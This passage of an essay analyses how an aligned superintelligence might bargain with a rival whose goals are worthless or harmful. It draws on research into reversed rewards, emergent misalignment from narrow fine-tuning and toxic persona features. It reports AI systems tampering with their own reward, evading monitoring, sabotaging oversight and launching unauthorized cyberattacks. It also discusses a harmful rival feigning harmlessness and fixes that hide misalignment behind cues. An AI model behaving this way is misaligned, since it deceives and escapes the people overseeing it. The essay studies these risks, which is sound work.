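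If the rule against harmful spending makes the money worth a tenth less to an AI, the substitution formula implies that humans need to offer about 11% more. An AI that wants only abhorrent things gets nothing from the offer and has no reason to cooperate. One that also wants harmless things may cooperate, but only if someone can make sure that the payment goes to those. The foundation's trustees could do this, because they would hold the money. They would have more trouble with a space probe, since they couldn't easily check what it built after it had left. It may also be unclear what counts as harmful. For example, one of the rewards Redwood Research mentions is running copies of the AI on inputs of its choice, and nobody knows whether such copies could suffer.

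If the limit can't be enforced, humans lose a lot by paying a harmful AI, even when it offers valuable help. Suppose humans promise an early AI 1% of the future for helping to prevent a takeover by a later AI with worthless goals. If the early AI's goals are worthless too, humans lose 1% of the value they could expect. If it spends the 1% on something with a *d* of 9, they lose 10%. For the deal to be worthwhile, the harmful AI's help would have to lower the chance of losing everything to the later AI by about ten percentage points, compared with only one for a harmless AI.

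These early AIs are in a weak position, so humans can require that payments do no harm and walk away if the AI refuses. A superintelligent rival with half of the universe already owns the resources it would use for harm, and no trustee controls its access to them. The aligned side therefore can't impose the same condition. It has to get the rival to agree to do no harm anywhere in its territory, by compensating it for the substitution cost.

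## Bargaining when the rival's goals are uncertain

Offering a rival concessions to make something harmless is sensible only if it would otherwise make something terrible, and the aligned side may not know whether it would. A rival that has made only paperclips so far may want nothing else, or it may be waiting for a treaty before it starts on what it really wants. The aligned side needs a rough estimate of how likely each kind of rival is, and a way to bargain based on that estimate.

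### How likely is a harmful rival?

Yudkowsky's earlier argument for expecting a rival with worthless goals rather than actively harmful ones is that few goals lead to anything worse than death. A superintelligence told to make as much helium as possible would do worse than kill everyone only if its goal also favoured misery. He describes fates worse than death as a much smaller target than extinction, though he adds "we sure hope so".

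Counting possible goals gives the right odds of a terrible one only if developers choose at random. Developers aim at human values (V), and a single sign error turns V into −V, so they are much more likely to produce −V than a random choice would be. Yudkowsky allows for this by asking designers to keep their designs far from terrible goals instead of trusting that such goals are rare. He also describes a danger that doesn't require a reversed goal. If an AI optimizes V and is vulnerable to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the worst outcome according to V, and someone may carry out that threat.

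Tomasik, in his near-miss essay at Reducing Suffering, compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the result would be something like a paperclip maximizer, and the risk would be almost zero. If the research succeeded perfectly, the risk would be zero. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so whether a little more research makes a near miss more or less likely depends on which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik doesn't claim to know. He thinks people who worry about near misses would do better to study how to avoid them than to try to change the total amount of alignment research.

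The curve shows how likely humanity is to produce a near miss, but an aligned side that already faces a misaligned rival needs to know what share of misaligned AIs are near misses. Suppose that with moderate effort, 60% of AIs end up with worthless goals, 20% are near misses and 20% are aligned. With great effort, the figures are 4%, 6% and 90%. The extra effort cuts the risk of a near miss from 20% to 6%, but raises the chance that a given misaligned AI is a near miss from 25% to 60%. These numbers are invented, and greater effort might not change the mix in this way. But if it does, the aligned side should worry more about a rival whose builders tried hard to give it human values than about one whose builders hardly tried.

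Near misses also happen without AI. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, so people now trap animals to sell for release, and often trap them again. If nobody cared about animals, nobody would catch them for this purpose. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still reduces more suffering than it causes.

He isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than paperclip maximizers. But he thinks AIs like the one in SignFlip could be so devastating that, even if very unlikely, they might make near misses the greater danger.

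### A reversed reward in 2019

OpenAI researchers once made a sign error of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that people liked. People repeatedly picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which text people will prefer. They then trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

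A model that chases a score too hard starts to write nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the model was maximizing

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ),

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, and the model ended up seeking low ratings while still writing natural English.

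The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote only such text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any of the people rating the text halt the training, as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The accident shows that competent developers can reverse a goal without noticing, and that the reversed system can remain competent. That competence may depend on luck, though, since a bug that affected the reward slightly differently would have produced a useless model. The text was the worst possible only according to the ratings, and the raters had marked down sexual content most heavily, not suffering. A reversed AI would therefore have a high *d* only if its original goal ranked suffering lowest. This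 is a reason to take seriously Yudkowsky's advice to give early AIs a single "bad" label for death and everything worse.

Reward models can also come to favor harmful answers without a sign error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training reward models on 1,000 harmful pairs of answers about medicine or finance, to see whether they would then score harmful answers higher on other subjects too. As a control, another reward model was trained on pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one counted as better. None of the language models trained on the harmful pairs favored harmful answers nearly as strongly as the reward model trained on them did. If this holds more widely, the reward model that shapes an AI's goals may be easier to corrupt than the AI itself.

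### Hostile answers from narrow training

In the experiment mentioned earlier in connection with spite, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small dataset, without using a reversed reward. The dataset had 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. None of the examples mentioned the holes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it praised the Nazis and advised a woman who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

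The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 questions that the researchers had selected, and 5.9% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave them less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when someone asked it for code. Open models from other developers gave them too.

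The researchers also tried other kinds of training to find out what was causing the answers. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes, models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code itself therefore couldn't be the whole cause. The original training also hadn't simply removed the model's refusals. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to harmless questions much more often than models fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests.

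Nadaf later repeated the comparison on a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, and didn't get the same result. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. At the very first step of training, however, the insecure code consistently pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers. The difference was about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common.

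Other narrow datasets had stronger effects. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated good and bad advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Only the bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The researchers got the same effect from reinforcement learning, where a grader gave a reasoning model higher scores for wrong answers. A score contains much less information than thousands of written examples, so they concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

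Betley's group got hostile answers after training a model on numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 1488. In a later experiment by the same organization, a model trained on harmless facts about a person's tastes, including his favourite soup and composer, began to identify as Adolf Hitler. Qureshi, who interviewed the organization's founder, Owain Evans, for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026, noted that this data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

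### Explanations

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern they called a "toxic persona" that grew stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Some of the reasoning models trained on bad advice mentioned having a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. Training on only about 200 harmless examples made a model that had learned insecure code behave normally again.

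This suggests that a language model learns about many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act more like a villain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to similar patterns in open models, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single patterns made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Nadaf found a shared persona structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour.

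Other researchers disagree about the mechanism. According to one account mentioned in *Follow the Gradient*, behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for a model than behaving badly on one task only, and fits the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If they are right, the hostile answers come from this damage, and there may be no villainous character with stable aims behind them.

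### From answers to goals

These results weaken the narrow-target argument for systems like today's. A wish to harm people may be rare among all possible goals, but a model trained on human writing has learned about people who have that wish, and further training on a few thousand examples of bad code can lead the model to express it. An AI built without human text, such as one from another galaxy, wouldn't have this problem, though it might have learned about similar malice from its own builders.

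The results are much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with a galaxy. The models answered short questions, and most of the answers were normal. "They're not coherent", Evans told Quanta Magazine. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Telling someone to rob a bank and wanting to enslave humanity both fit this definition, but neither shows whether an AI would fill its territory with suffering or with paperclips.

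A single rate of misaligned answers is also a poor guide to the kind of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each after fine-tuning on thirteen different datasets. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. Models with almost the same overall rate could behave very differently. The paper also cites an observation by Wang and colleagues that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. The eight behaviours don't include wanting others to suffer for its own sake, the trait that would matter most in a bargain, though anti-human sentiment is probably the closest.

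The companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers a hopeful reading of the Betley result, that training an AI to be good in one way might make it good in many. Its page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* argues that this is mildly good news about weak AIs and hardly matters for a superintelligence. An AI may have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. The important part is the machinery that chooses which "mask" to wear, and nobody knows how to make that machinery pursue one particular concept. The same argument should apply to evil masks. If light training can make a model profess either virtue or vice, neither is much evidence about the goals it would have as a superintelligence.

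Another experiment produced something closer to a rival with an indifferent goal. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a large model trained in 80 environments that its developers knew it could cheat. In simulations it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it appeared to seek only the reward for its current task, and to do harm because that helped it get the reward. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to get rewards beyond that task. Wang and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale: a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

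Nobody can derive a probability of a harmful superintelligence from this evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. The evidence justifies taking the possibility seriously, and perhaps not much more. The 5% in the next example is an assumption.

### Bargaining with an average rival

Suppose the aligned side thinks a rival is 95% likely to be worthless and 5% likely to be harmful with a *d* of 20. In the earlier model, the values of a deal and a war are both linear in *d*, so if the aligned side cares about the average result, it can replace *d* with its expected value, 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1. With even odds of winning and a war that destroys a fifth of everything, it should demand at least 0.50 of the resources, instead of the 0.40 it would accept from a rival it knew to be worthless.

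At a share of 0.50, the aligned side does 0.10 better with a deal than with war if the rival's goals are worthless. If they are harmful, the deal is worth −9.5 and war −7.6, so the aligned side does 1.9 worse with the deal. That loss is 19 times as large as the gain but 19 times less likely, so the deal and war have the same expected value.

A small shortfall in territory does far more damage when the rival is harmful, so averaging the smallest acceptable share for each kind of rival gives a figure that is too low. The average is about 0.41, because the share for a *d* of 20 is 0.59 but has a weight of only 5%. At 0.41 the deal is worth −0.18 on average, while war is worth zero.

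| Chance that the rival is harmful | *d* if it is | Expected *d* | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.60 |

Actively harmful goals can therefore matter a great deal even if the rival is unlikely to have them. If the worst use of a galaxy is 10,000 times as bad as the best use is good, a one in 10,000 chance that the rival would choose the worst use affects the bargain as much as certainty that its use would be as bad as the best use is good. Yudkowsky wants to avoid even tiny probabilities of such outcomes for a similar reason. But the aligned side has no good way to tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and the two justify different demands.

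An aligned side that thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture has nothing to gain from a deal with a torturer. On this view, the expected *d* is infinite if there is any chance that the rival is a torturer, so the aligned side also has nothing to gain from a deal with a rival that is almost certainly a harmless paperclip maximizer. People who hold this view need some way to ignore very small probabilities, or they will treat a 1% suspicion and a 99% suspicion alike.

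Suspicion also makes accidental wars more likely. With an expected *d* of 1, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of the odds differ by no more than 12.5 percentage points, half the limit for a rival known to be worthless. A paperclip maximizer could end up in a war because the other side saw a 5% chance that it was something else.

Using the average assumes that both kinds of rival are equally strong and would accept the same offers, but a very spiteful rival wouldn't. If it dislikes the aligned side having a unit as much as it likes having one itself, it won't let the aligned side keep more than 0.50. A paperclip maximizer would accept an offer that leaves the aligned side with 0.55, but this rival would refuse, so the aligned side could identify it by its refusal. War is then better for the aligned side than the deal it offered, at −7.6 instead of −8.45. An exactly reversed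 AI is more dangerous because it would accept the offer as readily as a paperclip maximizer. When *d* is 20, it dislikes the aligned side's galaxies only a twentieth as much as it likes its own.

### Why a harmful rival would pose as a worthless one

If the two sides split the difference, as in Nash's solution to this model, the rival's share depends on what the aligned side believes about the rival.

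| What the aligned side believes | Aligned side's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is worthless | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% chance that *d* is 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| *d* is certainly 20 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

A harmful rival gains 9.5% of the universe, or nearly 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, by convincing the aligned side that its goals are merely worthless. A genuine paperclip maximizer loses 5%, or a billion galaxies, because the aligned side can't rule out that its goals are harmful, so it would like to prove that they aren't. If proof were easy, every worthless rival would offer it, and the aligned side could assume that any rival that didn't was harmful.

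Good behaviour is weak evidence that a rival is harmless, because a harmful AI loses little by pretending. If galaxies remain useful for a billion years, a harmful AI that made paperclips for the first million would lose only 0.1% of that time. Suppose the aligned side watches a rival for long enough that one harmful rival in ten would reveal itself. If the rival behaves well throughout, the chance that it is harmful falls only from 5% to about 4.5%, and the smallest acceptable share remains almost 0.50. Giving a rival its share in instalments, as suggested earlier, would help only if the instalments continued for a large part of the galaxies' useful life.

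The aligned side could try to read the rival's goals directly, as researchers have begun to do with language models. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from the aligned ones by the toxic persona pattern, sometimes before the models' answers showed any sign of misalignment. But their models couldn't prevent the inspection, and the researchers had the original models for comparison. A rival superintelligence would have to consent to an inspection and could prepare for one.

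Today's misaligned models sometimes report their own misalignment. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) mentions earlier evidence that models which behave harmfully also tend to rate themselves as harmful. But fine-tuning can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering its activations toward honesty raised the score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. An AI can apparently become more honest while remaining substantially misaligned, which would help a negotiator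 who only needed truthful answers.

Attempts to fix an AI can hide the problem instead. Domingues and colleagues report that some treatments for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains particular cues. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that naively training models to be aligned could make their misalignment harder to detect. In 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. These problems went unnoticed in systems much less capable than a superintelligence, and in most cases there was no sign that the system was trying to look harmless.

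A treaty could reduce what a harmful rival gains by lying about its goals. The aligned side could offer 0.45 of the resources on condition that the rival makes only paperclips or other things that both sides agree are harmless. A paperclip maximizer loses nothing from this condition and prefers 0.45 to the 0.40 it expects from war. A harmful rival that considered the substitute half as good as its first choice would value the offer at 0.225 and refuse, unless it thought it could cheat. The aligned side would then need to verify what the rival is making rather than what it wants, which inspectors have a much better chance of doing.

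A rival with worthless goals may also pretend to have harmful ones. Once the aligned side is known to give rivals a larger share for doing less harm, a paperclip maximizer might claim that it wants to torture people and needs compensation to refrain. A harmful rival could pose as worthless until it had secured its share of 0.50, then reveal its real goals and ask for compensation. With a substitution cost of 0.1, this would raise its share to 0.556. The aligned side can prevent this by including the condition against harm in the original treaty, while the rival still has to pretend that accepting it is no sacrifice.

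### When the aligned side doubts its own values

The aligned side could know what a rival makes and still not know how bad it is. Suppose the rival wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and fills its galaxies with computers. Some people think that only living things can feel, so they would value the region the same as empty space. Others think that minds can exist in any material, and some of them might worry that computation on this scale would include something that suffers. Tomasik, at Reducing Suffering, discusses this disagreement because it matters enormously for near misses. A region of space might hold far more artificial minds than biological ones, so the amount of misery in it depends heavily on whether artificial minds can suffer.

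Part of this uncertainty is about facts. A superintelligence might find out how feeling arises and whether the rival's computers feel anything. But it could learn everything about how the computers work and still not know whether a very simple kind of distress matters morally, or how much. An aligned side that is supposed to act on human values may find that humans have no settled answer.

The aligned side could treat moral theories as it treats kinds of rival. Suppose it is 90% confident in a theory on which the computers are worthless, and 10% confident in one on which each unit of them is ten times as bad as a unit in the aligned side's hands is good. The expected *d* seems to be 1, which would make the smallest acceptable share 0.50 again. But this assumes that a unit in the aligned side's hands matters equally on both theories, and the answer changes if it doesn't.

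| Stakes on the second theory, compared with the first | Expected *d* | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| The same | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ten times as large | 5.3 | 0.57 |

In the last row, a good unit is worth 1 on the first theory and 10 on the second, for an average of 1.9, while the rival's unit averages −10. Neither theory determines which row is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection to scoring the best feasible future at 1 on every view applies here too, because that scoring amounts to choosing a row without giving a reason. Two people with the same confidence in the same theories could therefore disagree about whether to accept 0.45.

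The aligned side could also be wrong about something it feels sure of. Tomasik mentions that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have accepted eternal torture for most of humanity as part of divine justice. An aligned side that acted for people with this belief might see nothing wrong with a rival that tormented sinners, or might even approve of it. Its *d* would be negative, and it would cede territory gladly. Tomasik thinks human values are less likely than an AI's to drift toward the very worst goals, because human brains are alike and share some basic instincts, but he also points out that vengeful feelings are still common. An aligned side that expected its people's moral views to improve would have reason to avoid permanent concessions on matters where those views had recently changed.

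Some of these doubts matter less if the rival can easily change what it makes. By the earlier rule, compensating the rival for making a substitute is worthwhile if the expected *d* is greater than *k*/(1 − *k*). If the expected *d* is only 0.11, the aligned side should still compensate the rival for a substitute that reduces the rival's value by up to a tenth, and if it is 5.3, by up to 84%. The rival in this example wants the digits of pi and presumably doesn't care what kind of machine produces them. The aligned side could ask it to use the kind least likely to feel anything, and would probably have to give up very little in return, without first deciding which moral theory is true.
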